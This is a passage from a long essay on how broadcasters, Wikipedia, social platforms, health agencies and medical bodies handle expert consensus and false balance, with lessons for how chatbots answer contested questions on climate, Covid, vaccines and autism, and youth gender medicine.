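Ofcom ruled in 2018 that both statements broke its rules, its first finding against the BBC since becoming the broadcaster's regulator in April 2017, according to The Press and Journal's *BBC Radio 4 Today programme found in breach of broadcasting rules*. In the passages quoted by BBC News' *BBC climate change interview breached broadcasting standards*, Ofcom said that the presenter should have been ready to challenge Lawson, and that the BBC should have made clear that his view ran counter to the weight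 of scientific opinion. It did not say there that he should have stayed off the air. Ofcom's position is close to the assertive form of the expert-consensus rule.

That September, the BBC sent its journalists a briefing, which Carbon Brief published in *BBC issues internal guidance on how to report climate change*. The BBC adopted the IPCC's position as the best science and told staff that "you do not need a 'denier' to balance the debate". It compared including a denier to having someone dispute the result of a finished football match. But the briefing also said that sceptics could have a place in debates about how fast the climate will change or what governments should do. A chatbot would have to make the same distinction between settled science, open research questions and policy.

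### When "settled" means fewer rules

An earlier Ofcom ruling with an odd consequence concerned *The Great Global Warming Swindle*, a documentary that Channel 4 broadcast in March 2007. The documentary denied that humans were causing global warming. The channel admitted that one temperature graph was labelled as running to 2000 when it should have ended in 1990.

Ofcom said in its *Broadcast Bulletin, Issue 114* (2008) that it had no power to require accuracy outside news and could not judge whether humans cause global warming. It asked only whether the film had misled viewers in a way likely to cause harm or offence, and decided it had not. The Independent reports that Ofcom applied the impartiality rules only to the last of the film's five parts, because the first four did not deal with political controversy or current policy. The fifth part, about the effect of climate policy on developing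 countries, broke the rules.

Ofcom therefore found that the film breached impartiality rules in the part about policy, where people can reasonably disagree, but not in the parts that contradicted the scientific consensus. Because the science was settled, a film that denied it did not have to include the other side. In Ofcom Swindle Complaint's *Press and Blog Coverage*, the complainants objected that Ofcom had called the same science both controversial and uncontroversial.

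An AI developer could make the same mistake by telling a model to be balanced on controversial subjects without also telling it to be accurate on all of them.

### Complaints and rule changes in 2025 and 2026

After the Lawson case, Ofcom opened no climate investigations for more than eight years. Down To Earth's *UK's broadcasting regulator Ofcom to investigate climate misinformation and bias* reports that Ofcom rejected all 1,221 complaints about climate misinformation between 2020 and 2025. In early 2026, the Good Law Project, a campaign group, threatened legal action, and Ofcom withdrew two refusals to investigate Talk, a radio station that also streams its programmes as video.

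An Ofcom director told MPs that the lack of investigations probably meant broadcasters understood the rules, according to The Ecologist's *Ofcom 'investigating climate denial'*. The Good Law Project said it meant Ofcom wasn't enforcing them. The number of complaints doesn't show which explanation is right, since one programme can attract hundreds.

Ofcom also opened an investigation into GB News over an interview in which Donald Trump called climate change a hoax. According to Climate Skeptic's *Ofcom Should Investigate the BBC for Climate Bias, Not GB News*, Ofcom declined to investigate the first broadcast because a panel discussion had offered other views, but decided to investigate a repeat shown twelve hours later. Climate Skeptic objects that the public has a right to hear what a president thinks, but Ofcom's concern seems to be whether viewers also heard other views, since it did not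 investigate the first broadcast.

By late September, Ofcom had ten open investigations into Talk, some about subjects other than climate, according to The New World's *How toxic Talk become Britain's most investigated channel* (2026), a hostile opinion column. One of the newest is about a guest from the foundation Lawson started, who called RCP 8.5, a climate scenario with very high emissions, the product of "junk numbers", and the presenter agreed.

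This claim is harder to judge than Lawson's claim about cooling. In 2020, the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that RCP 8.5 had become unlikely and that people should stop presenting it as the path the world is on. The guest exaggerated a criticism that mainstream researchers also make, which a regulator would miss if it treated everything about climate change as settled.

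Some critics want Ofcom to be much stricter. Barnett (2026), in *Ofcom is not doing its job on impartiality*, argues that Ofcom tolerates one-sided programmes by falsely distinguishing news from current affairs. A court has pushed it to be less strict. Tobitt reports in Press Gazette that a High Court judge quashed two of Ofcom's decisions against GB News over programmes presented by politicians. Ofcom withdrew three more, dropped five investigations and issued new guidance in October 2025 on when politicians can present news.

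The following month, the *Daily Telegraph* published a leaked memo by Michael Prescott, a former adviser to the BBC's editorial standards committee, criticising the editing of a Trump speech in a documentary and the BBC's coverage of Gaza and transgender issues. The director-general and the head of news resigned. Jones thought the BBC gave fringe views too much time on a settled question. Prescott's memo shows the opposite risk, because he thought that, on transgender issues, specialist reporters had kept one side of an unsettled question off the air.

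### How common is false balance?

Most criticism of false balance goes back to a study of American newspapers. In *Balance as Bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) drew 636 articles at random from 3,543 that the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Wall Street Journal* had published on global warming between 1988 and 2002. In coverage of whether humans contribute to warming:

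- 53% gave roughly equal attention to human and purely natural causes
- 35% included both but emphasised the human contribution
- 6% emphasised doubts about the human contribution
- 6% presented only the human contribution

An even-handed article was easier to defend in 1989 than in 2002, because the IPCC first reported a discernible human influence on climate in 1995. Some of the balanced articles date from before that report.

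The pattern has since faded in newspapers. McAllister and colleagues (2021) examined 4,856 articles from 2005 to 2019 in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and judged that 90% represented the science accurately. Some conservative papers did worse, including Britain's *Daily Mail* and Canada's *National Post*. The study didn't cover television, talk radio or social media, where the pattern may be more common.

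False balance also affects what people believe. During the British controversy over whether the MMR vaccine causes autism, researchers at Cardiff University found that 53% of people surveyed assumed that equal media coverage of both sides meant there was equal evidence for each. Only 23% knew that most of the evidence favoured the vaccine.

Reporting the numbers may not be enough to prevent this. In experiments published in 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler told participants how many experts on a panel agreed or disagreed with various claims. Participants who also read a comment from an expert on each side were worse at telling strong agreement from weak. A chatbot that says 95% of experts agree and then writes one paragraph for each side could have the same effect.

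### Wikipedia's three groups

Wikipedia's neutrality policy tells editors to cover significant views in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources, such as academic journals, textbooks and established newspapers. The number of editors or members of the public who hold a view doesn't count. The policy sorts views into three groups, following a message that the site's co-founder Jimmy Wales wrote in 2003:

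- For a majority view, editors should easily find support in standard reference works.
- For a significant minority view, they should easily be able to name prominent supporters.
- A view that only a tiny minority holds should be left out, even if it is true, except perhaps in an article about the view itself.

This test saves editors from estimating percentages. It would have worked well for continental drift in 1930, because anyone could have named Arthur Holmes and Reginald Daly as supporters, but badly for ulcers in 1984, when the bacterial theory had few supporters and none was famous. It can also favour views with rich sponsors. Ronald Fisher's fame would have made doubt that smoking causes lung cancer look like a significant minority view.

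Under a companion guideline on fringe theories, editors should distinguish pseudoscience from alternatives that scientists are seriously debating. The guideline has used continental drift as an example of the second, with the explanation that scientists criticised the theory because nobody knew a mechanism and accepted it once they found one. Oreskes rejects this explanation. Wikipedia's editors can repeat a common mistake when enough of their sources make it.

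Critics of the policy argue that the choice of sources decides the result. Suppose six newspapers take one side of a dispute and four take the other. If editors classify three of the four as unreliable, the majority's share of usable sources rises from 60% to 86%. Wikipedia's editors keep a public list of such ratings. They restricted use of the *Daily Mail* in 2017 and rate Fox News as generally unreliable on politics and science. Larry Sanger, the site's other co-founder, has called for Wikipedia to end source blacklists and allow competing articles on the same subject.

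Sanger's objection is strongest on political subjects, where much of the evidence about which views are prominent comes from the press. It matters less in physics, where editors can use journals and textbooks. Editors can also defend many of the ratings by pointing to a newspaper's record of publishing false stories.

The political scientist Sverrir Steinsson studied how Wikipedia became more critical of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories over the years. He found that editors who supported fringe content lost early disputes about what the rules meant, and then left or were forced out. He thinks this made the encyclopedia more reliable. It also makes agreement among the remaining editors weaker evidence than it looks, because many who disagreed have gone.

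### Closing a question too early

Broadcasters can also help correct an outdated consensus. In 1994, when many doctors still treated ulcers with acid-reducing drugs alone, the BBC showed *Ulcer Wars*, a documentary about Barry Marshall. A producer who deferred to ordinary medical practice might have turned the film down, and some viewers would have waited longer to hear about a cure.

The MMR scare also began with a doctor who challenged the medical establishment, but an editor could have told the two cases apart at the time. Controlled trials supported Marshall's claim, while Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper described twelve children and had no comparison group. Most doctors disagreed with both men for a while, so an editor had to look at the evidence as well.

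A second danger is that a broadcaster treats a ruling on the science as if it also settled the policy. On one of the Talk programmes under investigation, a guest called the government's energy policies "suicidal" and "driven by pseudoscience in many cases". The first phrase is an opinion about policy, while the second is at least partly a claim about science. If a presenter had replied only that the science is settled, that would not have answered the guest's objection to the policy. Lawson was unreliable on temperatures, but as a former chancellor he had relevant experience on the cost of cutting emissions.

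In *Ofcom ruling on C4 'Swindle' programme*, the climate researcher Mike Hulme wrote that it was no longer possible to separate climate science cleanly from its political representations. People do mix the two, often in one sentence, but an editor or a chatbot can still answer each part separately.

### What carries over to a chatbot

A radio interview may last five minutes, so every minute for one guest is a minute less for another. A chatbot can always write another paragraph, though readers may not finish it. They can also ask a follow-up question, which makes a short first answer less risky. Someone who asks whether RCP 8.5 is junk could get this:

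> RCP 8.5 assumes very high emissions. Many researchers now think emissions are unlikely to rise that far, so it's a poor guide to where the world is heading. Studies still use it to explore extreme outcomes. Doubts about this scenario don't change the finding that humans are warming the planet.

A user who wants more can then ask who criticised the scenario and why. But people can't ask about a view they have never heard of. Ofcom tells news broadcasters not to assume their audience knows the alternative views, and a chatbot should likewise name any significant minority view in its first answer.

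Ofcom also says in its guidance that presenters must not bring up opposing views only to dismiss them, and that phone-in shows must not "manufacture" callers to fill a gap. A chatbot asked for both sides of a question could easily make similar mistakes by writing a weak version of one side or inventing an argument that nobody makes.

Ofcom lets broadcasters balance a subject over a series of programmes, but this doesn't work for chatbots. A broadcaster can show one side on Monday and the other on Tuesday to roughly the same audience. A chatbot that gives one user the majority view and another the minority view has misled both, even if its answers are balanced on average.

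The largest difference is that outside experts can check broadcasts and Wikipedia articles more easily than chatbot answers. Two scientists could complain about Lawson because they had access to the same interview as everyone else. A chatbot's answer is usually private and may differ from the one the next person gets, so an expert who could spot an error may never see it. Wikipedia has no regulator like Ofcom either, but anyone can read its articles, see who changed them and challenge the sources.

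Ofcom reported in September 2026 that one in five UK adults use AI tools to keep up with the news. Developers could make outside checks easier by regularly publishing their models' answers to a fixed list of disputed questions, along with the sources used and any changes since the last edition.

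## Health authorities as the boundary: pandemic platform rules and the CDC's change on vaccines

Ofcom took about eight months to rule on one radio interview with Nigel Lawson. In early 2020, YouTube and Facebook had to make similar decisions within hours about millions of posts on a new virus. Both companies mostly deferred to health authorities. They were applying the excluding form of the expert-consensus rule, except that they went by what official bodies advised instead of what researchers agreed on. This was probably the largest trial of such a rule before chatbots.

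### What the platforms removed

In a summary of its rules, YouTube said it banned content that "contradicts medical information about COVID-19" from local health authorities or the World Health Organization (WHO). Susan Wojcicki, then its chief executive, told CNN that anything against WHO recommendations "would be a violation of our policy", according to Gigafact. A spokesperson told the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, that the rule covered both how the virus spreads and how to treat it. YouTube enforced the rule according to the "evolving guidance" of the WHO and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, so the same video could break the rule one month and comply with it the next.

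Facebook removed less at first. In *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation*, Rosen (2020) wrote that Facebook took down claims that could cause imminent physical harm, such as the claim that drinking bleach cures the virus, and put warning labels on other posts that fact-checkers rated false. In April 2020, it labelled about 50 million posts based on some 7,500 fact-checking articles. That is an average of nearly 7,000 posts per article, so one mistaken article could have led Facebook to mislabel thousands of posts.

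In February 2021, after consulting the WHO and others, Facebook began removing a longer list of claims, including that Covid is "man-made or manufactured" and that vaccines "are toxic, dangerous or cause autism". Researchers had spent two decades testing the autism claim, but nobody had settled where the virus came from.

Much of what the companies removed was plainly false, and some of it was dangerous. The rule worked worst when officials sounded certain before the evidence justified it.

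### Is the virus airborne?

On 28 March 2020, the WHO posted on social media, "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." It believed the virus travelled mainly in droplets heavy enough to fall to the ground within about a metre.

Many infection-control doctors, including some who advised the WHO, called a particle airborne only if it was smaller than about 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). Aerosol scientists, who study how particles move through air, thought this cut-off made no physical sense. In still air, a small droplet takes roughly

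t = 18μh / (ρgd²)

to fall from height h, where d is the droplet's diameter, ρ its density, μ the viscosity of air and g the acceleration due to gravity. From a mouth 1.5 metres above the floor, a 100-micrometre droplet lands in about 5 seconds, a 10-micrometre droplet in 8 minutes and a 5-micrometre droplet in 33 minutes. A droplet twice the size of the cut-off can therefore drift across a room, and evaporation shrinks it on the way.

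A team that included the aerosol scientist Linsey Marr later traced the 5-micrometre figure to tuberculosis research, which had found that only particles about that small reach deep into the lungs. Medical texts had then repeated the figure as the size below which particles stay in the air.

Outbreaks also provided evidence of airborne spread. In March 2020, a singer with symptoms attended a choir practice in Skagit County, Washington, and 52 of the 60 other people there became confirmed or probable cases. This is hard to explain with droplets that fall within a metre, although the singers also shared snacks and stacked chairs together.

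That July, Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton published a letter, backed by 239 scientists, asking health authorities to recognise airborne spread. Within days, the WHO accepted that it could not rule out short-range spread through the air in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. It didn't plainly use the word "airborne" in its public advice until December 2021. In 2024 it proposed new terms that drop the 5-micrometre boundary and describe people as breathing out "infectious respiratory particles" of many sizes that spread "through the air".

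The doctors had reasons to doubt that Covid was airborne. It seemed to spread less readily than measles, the standard example of an airborne disease, and hospitals were short of the respirators that staff would have needed if it was airborne. The shortage was a reason to ration respirators, but it had no bearing on how the virus spread. Official advice often combines a judgement about the evidence with one about what is practical, and people who read only the advice can't separate the two.

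If Morawska had posted a video in April 2020 explaining that the virus was airborne, the video would have broken YouTube's rule as written. There seems to be no public count of how many such videos YouTube removed, if any.

A poll of doctors might not have helped, because most would probably have repeated the WHO's view. The letter's 239 supporters were a tiny share of the world's scientists, but many specialised in the disputed question, so their dissent deserved far more weight than a headcount would give it. An assistant in April 2020 could have said that the WHO thought airborne spread unlikely outside certain medical procedures, that many aerosol scientists disagreed, and that opening a window was an easy precaution either way.

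### Did the virus come from a laboratory?

On 19 February 2020, *The Lancet* published a statement by 27 scientists who wrote that they "strongly condemn conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". They declared no competing interests.

Peter Daszak, president of the EcoHealth Alliance, had drafted the statement. His nonprofit had passed US grant money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology for research on bat coronaviruses. Emails released under public records law later that year showed that he had organised the signatures and didn't want readers to link the statement to any one organisation. *The Lancet* published a fuller disclosure in June 2021.

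The signatories may well have believed the whole statement, but their signatures were not 27 independent judgements, and readers couldn't know that its organiser had a stake in the answer. The statement created an impression of consensus before anyone had surveyed the field.

Facebook's ban on the "man-made" claim lasted three and a half months. It ended on 26 May 2021, the day President Biden ordered US intelligence agencies to look further into the virus's origin, as Fortune (2021) reports. Little new evidence about the virus had appeared in the meantime, so the ban seems to have ended because the question had become respectable. Earlier in May, 18 scientists had written in *Science* that an accidental release and a natural spillover from animals both remained viable explanations.

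Facebook had also blurred the claim that the COVID-19 virus was manufactured with the claim that it came from a laboratory. A laboratory can release a natural virus that its staff collected from wild animals. Almost all US intelligence agencies, including some that suspect a laboratory accident, think the COVID-19 virus was not genetically engineered.

In 2024, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, published a survey in which it asked 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other researchers how likely they thought each explanation of COVID-19's origin was. The table compares their answers with the latest known positions of official bodies.

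| Group | Position on Covid's origin |
|---|---|
| 168 surveyed experts (2024) | On average, 77% for natural spillover and 21% for a research accident |
| The WHO's advisory group (2025) | The available evidence favours spillover from animals, but China has not shared the data needed to exclude a laboratory accident |
| FBI | Laboratory accident, with moderate confidence |
| CIA (since January 2025) and US Department of Energy | Laboratory accident, with low confidence |
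| US National Intelligence Council and four other agencies (2023) | Natural origin, with low confidence |

The proportional form of the rule would give natural spillover 231 words (77%) of a 300-word answer and an accident 63 (21%). But these percentages are averages of the probabilities experts gave, so they don't show how many experts favor each explanation. A virologist who puts the chance of an accident at 21% still thinks spillover is much more likely. The intelligence agencies may have seen secret evidence, but outsiders can't check it, and most of the agencies have little confidence in their own conclusions.

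In April 2025, the White House replaced the government's Covid information site with a page of arguments that the virus leaked from a laboratory. A model that followed official bodies might have refused to discuss a laboratory origin in early 2021 and presented it to Americans as fact four years later, though neither answer would have matched what specialists thought.

### The platforms step back

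Twitter stopped enforcing its Covid misinformation rules in November 2022. Meta, which owns Facebook, dropped its own rules in 2023 in countries where the emergency had ended. In January 2025, it announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States. In September 2025, YouTube's parent company told Congress that it would give creators banned under its old Covid rules a chance to return.

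YouTube still removes some medical claims. In December 2024, its *Medical misinformation policy* banned content that contradicted either local health authorities or the WHO. The current version no longer refers to the WHO, so the rule now depends on each country's health authorities. The policy still lists the claim that the MMR vaccine (against measles, mumps and rubella) causes autism as an example of banned content.

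That example became awkward in November 2025, when the CDC stopped firmly rejecting a link between vaccines and autism. An American paediatrician who says in a video that vaccines don't cause autism now contradicts a statement by the national health authority. YouTube warns that its policies may lag behind official guidance, and on this claim the lag keeps its rule consistent with the research.

### The CDC's new page on autism

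Until 19 November 2025, the CDC told the public that studies had shown no link between vaccines and autism. It then published new text, titled *Autism and Vaccines*, calling the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim". It argued that research had not ruled out a role for infant vaccines. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, told the *New York Times* that he had ordered the change himself.

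The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", stayed, but with an asterisk. According to a footnote, it remained because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. The chair, Bill Cassidy, is a doctor who had voted to confirm Kennedy after being promised that such statements would stay.

To justify the change, the department cited the Data Quality Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure that the information they publish is objective and of good quality. It argued that the old statement went further than the studies supported. Its communications director told CBS News that studies had not "definitively ruled out potential associations", and a spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (2025) that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link.

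The CDC's scientific argument starts from a real gap, since researchers have studied MMR far more than each of the vaccines babies receive earlier. In 2012, the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, found the evidence "inadequate to accept or reject" a causal link between autism and the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Government reviews in 2014 and 2021 reached the same conclusion. The CDC accepts that reviewers found strong evidence of no association between MMR and autism, but objects that all of it is observational.

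Reviewers write "inadequate to accept or reject" when they have too few good studies, whether or not anyone has grounds for suspicion. The phrase resembles the IPCC's "low confidence in a trend". Presenting it as a sign of danger is the same kind of mistake as presenting it as proof of safety.

### What a study can rule out

No study can show that an effect is exactly zero, but a large one can show that any effect must be small. In 2019, Anders Hviid and colleagues published a study of 657,461 Danish children, of whom about 1 in 100 received an autism diagnosis. Vaccinated children were diagnosed at 0.93 times the rate of unvaccinated children, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.02. The upper end would mean a 2% increase in risk, or

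0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002

which is two extra diagnoses for every 10,000 children. The best estimate points slightly the other way. Someone can truthfully say that this study doesn't "rule out" a link, but a parent who hears only that phrase will imagine a much larger risk.

The CDC is less demanding about evidence that vaccines might cause autism. It notes that autism diagnoses rose along with the number of infant vaccines, although many other things also changed after the 1980s, including how doctors diagnose autism. It also cites a Danish study of the aluminium compounds in some vaccines. The study found no increased risk of neurodevelopmental disorders overall, but the CDC picks out one result from the supplementary tables, a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome per extra milligram of aluminium among children born between 2007 and 2018.

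That study covered 50 conditions. If aluminium had no effect on any of them, and the results were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% threshold would be

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

and dividing the children by year of birth adds further chances. One such result is a reason to look again in new data, which the CDC also recommends. It is not much of a reason to withdraw a statement that rests on decades of research.

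*CDC website changed to include false claims that link autism and vaccines* (Goodman, 2025) quotes Alison Singer of the Autism Science Foundation, who considers this kind of wording a common tactic for casting doubt on vaccines. Tobacco companies used a similar tactic when they said that nobody had proved smoking causes cancer.

### Reactions, and the position in late 2026

Medical societies and patient groups objected at once. In AAFP's *Statement from Leading Medical, Health and Patient Advocacy Groups* (2025), they said that researchers around the world had studied the claim for more than 25 years and had all found no link between vaccines and autism. Paediatricians counted more than 40 studies covering 5.6 million people (Kekatos, 2025, *CDC webpage says link between autism and vaccines has been ignored*). Several doctors told CIDRAP News that they no longer trusted the agency (*After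 unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*). Other CDC and Food and Drug Administration pages still said there was no link, contradicting the changed page (HealthDay, 2025).

The department edited the page in July 2026, while Cassidy's committee was considering Erica Schwartz for CDC director. Owermohle (2026), in *Vote on CDC nominee clinched with change to CDC’s website*, quotes a new sentence saying that scientists "have not identified the root causes of autism". But Funk (2026), in *Cassidy Says He’ll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency’s Autism Statement*, reports that the edited page still described the claim that vaccines do not cause autism as not evidence-based. The Senate confirmed Schwartz in August by 51 votes to 44. Owermohle and Dillinger (2026), in *Dr. Erica Schwartz confirmed as CDC’s first official director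 in a year*, report that Cassidy said the administration had committed to removing more misinformation from the site.

Kennedy's own search for the causes of autism has produced no evidence against vaccines, according to CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s quiet hunt for autism culprits stalls*.

The childhood vaccine schedule is harder to follow:

- In January 2026, the department cut the number of vaccines it recommends for all children, citing practice in other countries.
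- In March, a federal judge blocked the cuts along with changes to the CDC's vaccine advisory committee, whose members Kennedy had replaced. Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026) covers the ruling.
- On 10 August, President Trump ordered new recommendations within 90 days, including separate measles, mumps and rubella shots.
- The department missed the deadline of 8 November, as reported in The Defender's *HHS Misses Deadline for Task Force Report on Safer Childhood Vaccines*. (The Defender belongs to Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group that Kennedy used to chair.)

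The government has appealed only against the block on its committee appointments, according to Jaxen's *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline*, an article in a newsletter sceptical of vaccines. If that is right, the January cuts were still blocked in mid-November. The committee's next meeting is due in February 2027.

Most Americans have not adopted the CDC's new position on vaccines and autism. In August 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,904 American adults which of two statements was closer to their view. According to International Business Times' *Most Americans Reject Vaccine-Autism Link, New Poll Finds*, 55% chose the paediatricians' statement that studies have repeatedly found no credible link, 18% chose the CDC's, and 27% were unsure. Those who were unsure are presumably the most likely to ask a chatbot.

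### Have chatbots followed the change?

No published test seems to have examined whether chatbots or AI search summaries changed their answers after November 2025. Chatbots rejected familiar vaccine myths in earlier tests, but those tests weren't designed to measure the effect of one agency's reversal.

A model relying on its training would probably still answer that there is no link, because that is the conclusion of nearly everything doctors and researchers have written on the subject. A model that searches the web is at greater risk of giving a wrong answer, because developers have good reason to rank government health sites highly and the CDC's page contains both answers. Depending on whether a summary quotes the page's heading or its first bullet point, a parent could read that vaccines do not cause autism or that nobody knows, with the CDC cited either way.

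Researchers could test this fairly easily by asking the same models whether vaccines cause autism under three conditions: with web search off, with web search on, and with the CDC's page pasted into the prompt. They would check whether the answer changed and whether it included the fact that medical societies disagree with the agency. Repeating the test from other countries would show whether the answer depends on the user's location.

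### When officials and researchers part

An official body's position is usually good evidence of what researchers think, because the body employs some of them and consults others. It stops being good evidence when something other than research determines the position. This happened at the WHO, where advisers from one speciality held on to an old definition in the case of airborne spread, and at the CDC, where a politician ordered the change on vaccines.

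An assistant can often tell whether research prompted an agency's new advice by checking which changed first. If the advice changed after new studies appeared, it probably reflects them. If the agency changes its advice while researchers, medical societies and other countries' agencies keep theirs, the assistant should stay with the researchers and tell the user about the disagreement. Anthropic's guidance to Claude allows this, unlike a rule such as YouTube's. In KANW's *Dr. Erica Schwartz confirmed as CDC director, filling a leadership vacuum* (2026), Georges Benjamin of the American Public Health Association says that people now have to "second-guess and verify" what the CDC tells them. Few parents have time to do that, so an assistant should do it for them.

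If a parent asks whether vaccines cause autism and mentions the CDC's website, a good answer might be:

> No, the research doesn't support that. Large studies covering millions of children have found no link, and the evidence is strongest for the MMR vaccine. The CDC used to say the same, but in November 2025 the US health secretary had its website changed to say that studies haven't ruled out a link. No study can rule out every tiny effect, but the best ones show that any effect of MMR would have to be very small. Paediatricians and other medical groups still say vaccines don't cause autism.

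This answer gives the CDC's official position and explains why it carries little weight here. Leaving it out would be a mistake, because the parent may find the CDC's page later and wonder what else the assistant has hidden.

Official bodies remain the right source for questions about their own decisions. A parent who asks which vaccines the government recommends for a two-month-old needs the schedule in force, because it can affect insurance and school entry. In November 2026, an assistant would have to distinguish the older CDC schedule from the January version that the court blocked and from the American Academy of Pediatrics' separate schedule. A model trained in February 2026 could easily present the blocked version as current, so it should look up the schedule and give the date.

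## Youth gender medicine: national expert bodies that disagree

National health bodies and medical societies have read much the same studies on youth gender medicine and given different advice, and qualified experts support each position. This makes the case harder than the CDC's change to its page on vaccines and autism. Medical societies and other countries' agencies kept their advice then, so it was easy to see that the CDC had moved away from the research.

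Gender dysphoria is the distress people feel when their gender identity doesn't match the sex recorded at their birth. Besides counselling, doctors can offer adolescents three kinds of treatment. Puberty blockers pause puberty by stopping the brain's signal to the ovaries or testes. Hormones (testosterone or oestrogen) make the body more masculine or feminine, and some of the changes, such as a deeper voice, are permanent. Surgery is rare before 18 and is usually breast removal.

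Most young people diagnosed with gender dysphoria take neither puberty blockers nor hormones. A declaration by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) cites a count of more than 120,000 children aged 6 to 17 with the diagnosis. Just over 17,000 of them, about one in seven, started either treatment.

The bodies disagree about whether the likely benefits of these treatments outweigh the harms for some adolescents and about how freely doctors should offer them while the evidence is limited.

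### Who recommends what

Palko, the council that decides which treatments Finnish public healthcare should offer, set out Finland's position in *Medical treatments for dysphoria associated with gender identity variations in minors* (2020). Sweden's National Board of Health and Welfare (Socialstyrelsen) gave its position in *Care of children and adolescents with gender dysphoria* (2022). In England, the National Health Service (NHS) asked the paediatrician Hilary Cass to lead the Cass Review, published as *Independent review of gender identity services for children and young people* (2024). The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published its own review in 2025.

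The other positions in the table come from professional societies, including the World Professional Association for Transgender Health (WPATH), the French society of paediatric endocrinologists, and a group of German, Austrian and Swiss societies whose guideline is in the AWMF register (2025).

| Date | Body | Puberty blockers | Hormones before 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Endocrine Society | Suggested from early puberty for those who meet its criteria | Recommended after assessment, usually from about 16 |
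| 2018, reaffirmed 2023 | American Academy of Pediatrics | Supports access, with families and doctors deciding | The same |
| 2020 | Palko, Finland | Case by case, after assessment at one of two university hospitals | Only if the identity is lasting and the distress severe |
| 2022 | WPATH | Supported from early puberty after assessment | Supported after assessment, with no fixed minimum age |
| 2022 | Socialstyrelsen, Sweden | In research or exceptional cases | In research or exceptional cases |
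| 2024 | Cass Review, England | Only in research | From 16, with "extreme caution" |
| 2024 | French paediatric endocrinologists | Supported after assessment | Supported after assessment |
| 2025 | German-language societies | Possible case by case | Possible case by case |
| 2025 | HHS, United States | Finds the risks too great for the evidence of benefit | The same |

Finland and Sweden restricted treatment but kept exceptions, and the supportive bodies call for an assessment first, so it would be wrong to divide these bodies into those that allow treatment and those that ban it. HHS is the only one in the table that finds no place for the drugs.

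Expert bodies within the same country also disagree. In 2024, Germany's national doctors' assembly voted to limit the treatments to controlled research. A year later, the German-language guideline supported them in individual cases. France's national health authority issued guidance for adults in 2025 and postponed guidance for minors.

### The American societies in 2026

On 3 February 2026, the American Society of Plastic Surgeons advised its members to delay chest, genital and facial surgery until patients are 19. It also saw "substantial uncertainty" about the long-term benefits of puberty blockers and hormones but made no recommendation on whether they should be available, according to Metro Weekly's *Plastic Surgeons Walk Back Support for Trans Youth Surgery* (2026). The next day, the American Medical Association agreed that surgery should generally wait until adulthood, but it still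 supports young people's access to gender-related care, according to HealthDay's *American Medical Association Says Gender Surgeries for Minors Should Wait* (2026).

The American Academy of Pediatrics and WPATH did not change their positions. The academy said it had never made a blanket recommendation for surgery on minors, so the disagreement among the American societies is narrower than it appeared in headlines.

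The plastic surgeons' statement is also weaker evidence than its prominence implies, because it doesn't add a third opinion to those of the Cass Review and the HHS review. The Independent's *Plastic surgeons group calls for delaying gender-affirming surgery until age 19* reports that the society relied heavily on those two reviews and made no independent assessment of the evidence.

### What "low certainty" means

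Most modern guideline writers use a system called GRADE, which has two separate steps. First, reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome, from high to very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies usually start at low. Reviewers then lower the rating if the studies are biased, inconsistent, imprecise or about a different kind of patient, and can raise it if the effect is very large. "Low certainty" means that the true effect may differ substantially from the measured one, so a treatment with this rating may still work.

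In the second step, a panel weighs benefits, harms and patients' wishes and makes a strong or weak recommendation. A weak recommendation means that well-informed people could reasonably choose differently.

The two main studies of blockers that Palko considered show why reviewers give the evidence low ratings. In the first, 70 adolescents took blockers for an average of two years. Their mood improved, but their gender dysphoria and body image did not. The second followed 201 adolescents. All had psychological support, and about half also started blockers after six months. Both groups were functioning better by the end. Clinicians had decided who started blockers, so the groups may have differed from the beginning, and nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the drug.

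The patients have also changed. The Cass Review reports that referrals to England's gender service for children rose from 51 in 2009 to 1,766 in 2016. Over the same period, referrals of adolescents registered female at birth rose from 15 to 1,071. The Dutch research that introduced blockers covered a small, carefully selected group whose dysphoria had begun in childhood, so its results may not apply to someone whose distress began at 14.

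### The York and McMaster reviews

A University of York team reviewed the research for Cass. It found 50 studies of puberty blockers but could draw no conclusions about their effect on dysphoria or mental health, though bone density might fall during treatment. It also found 53 studies of hormones, which gave some sign that mental health improves over the first year.

A separate team at McMaster University in Canada, including Gordon Guyatt, who helped to create the GRADE system for rating evidence, reviewed ten studies of puberty blockers and 24 of hormones. It rated the certainty of the evidence low or very low for most outcomes. According to Socialstyrelsen's summary, *Hormone treatment of children and adolescents with gender dysphoria*, by Sweden's health technology agency SBU, similarly found the evidence insufficient to assess the effects on dysphoria, psychosocial health or quality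 of life.

An appendix to the American review, HHS (2026), lists nine systematic reviews it rates at low risk of bias. Four are from York, three are from McMaster, and one is the journal version of the Swedish work. The teams judged the studies separately, so their agreement is good evidence that the research is weak. But their agreement adds no evidence about whether the treatments work, because they reviewed much the same studies.

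A long 2025 review commissioned by the state of Utah found support for the treatments' effectiveness, so reviewers disagree about how thin the evidence is. HHS discusses that review separately and leaves it off the list of nine.

### The same evidence, opposite advice

In 2017, the Endocrine Society rated the evidence for puberty blockers as low quality and made a weak recommendation to offer them. Five years later, Sweden made a weak recommendation against them, also on uncertain evidence. The two disagreed about what to recommend given such evidence, though neither had misread the studies.

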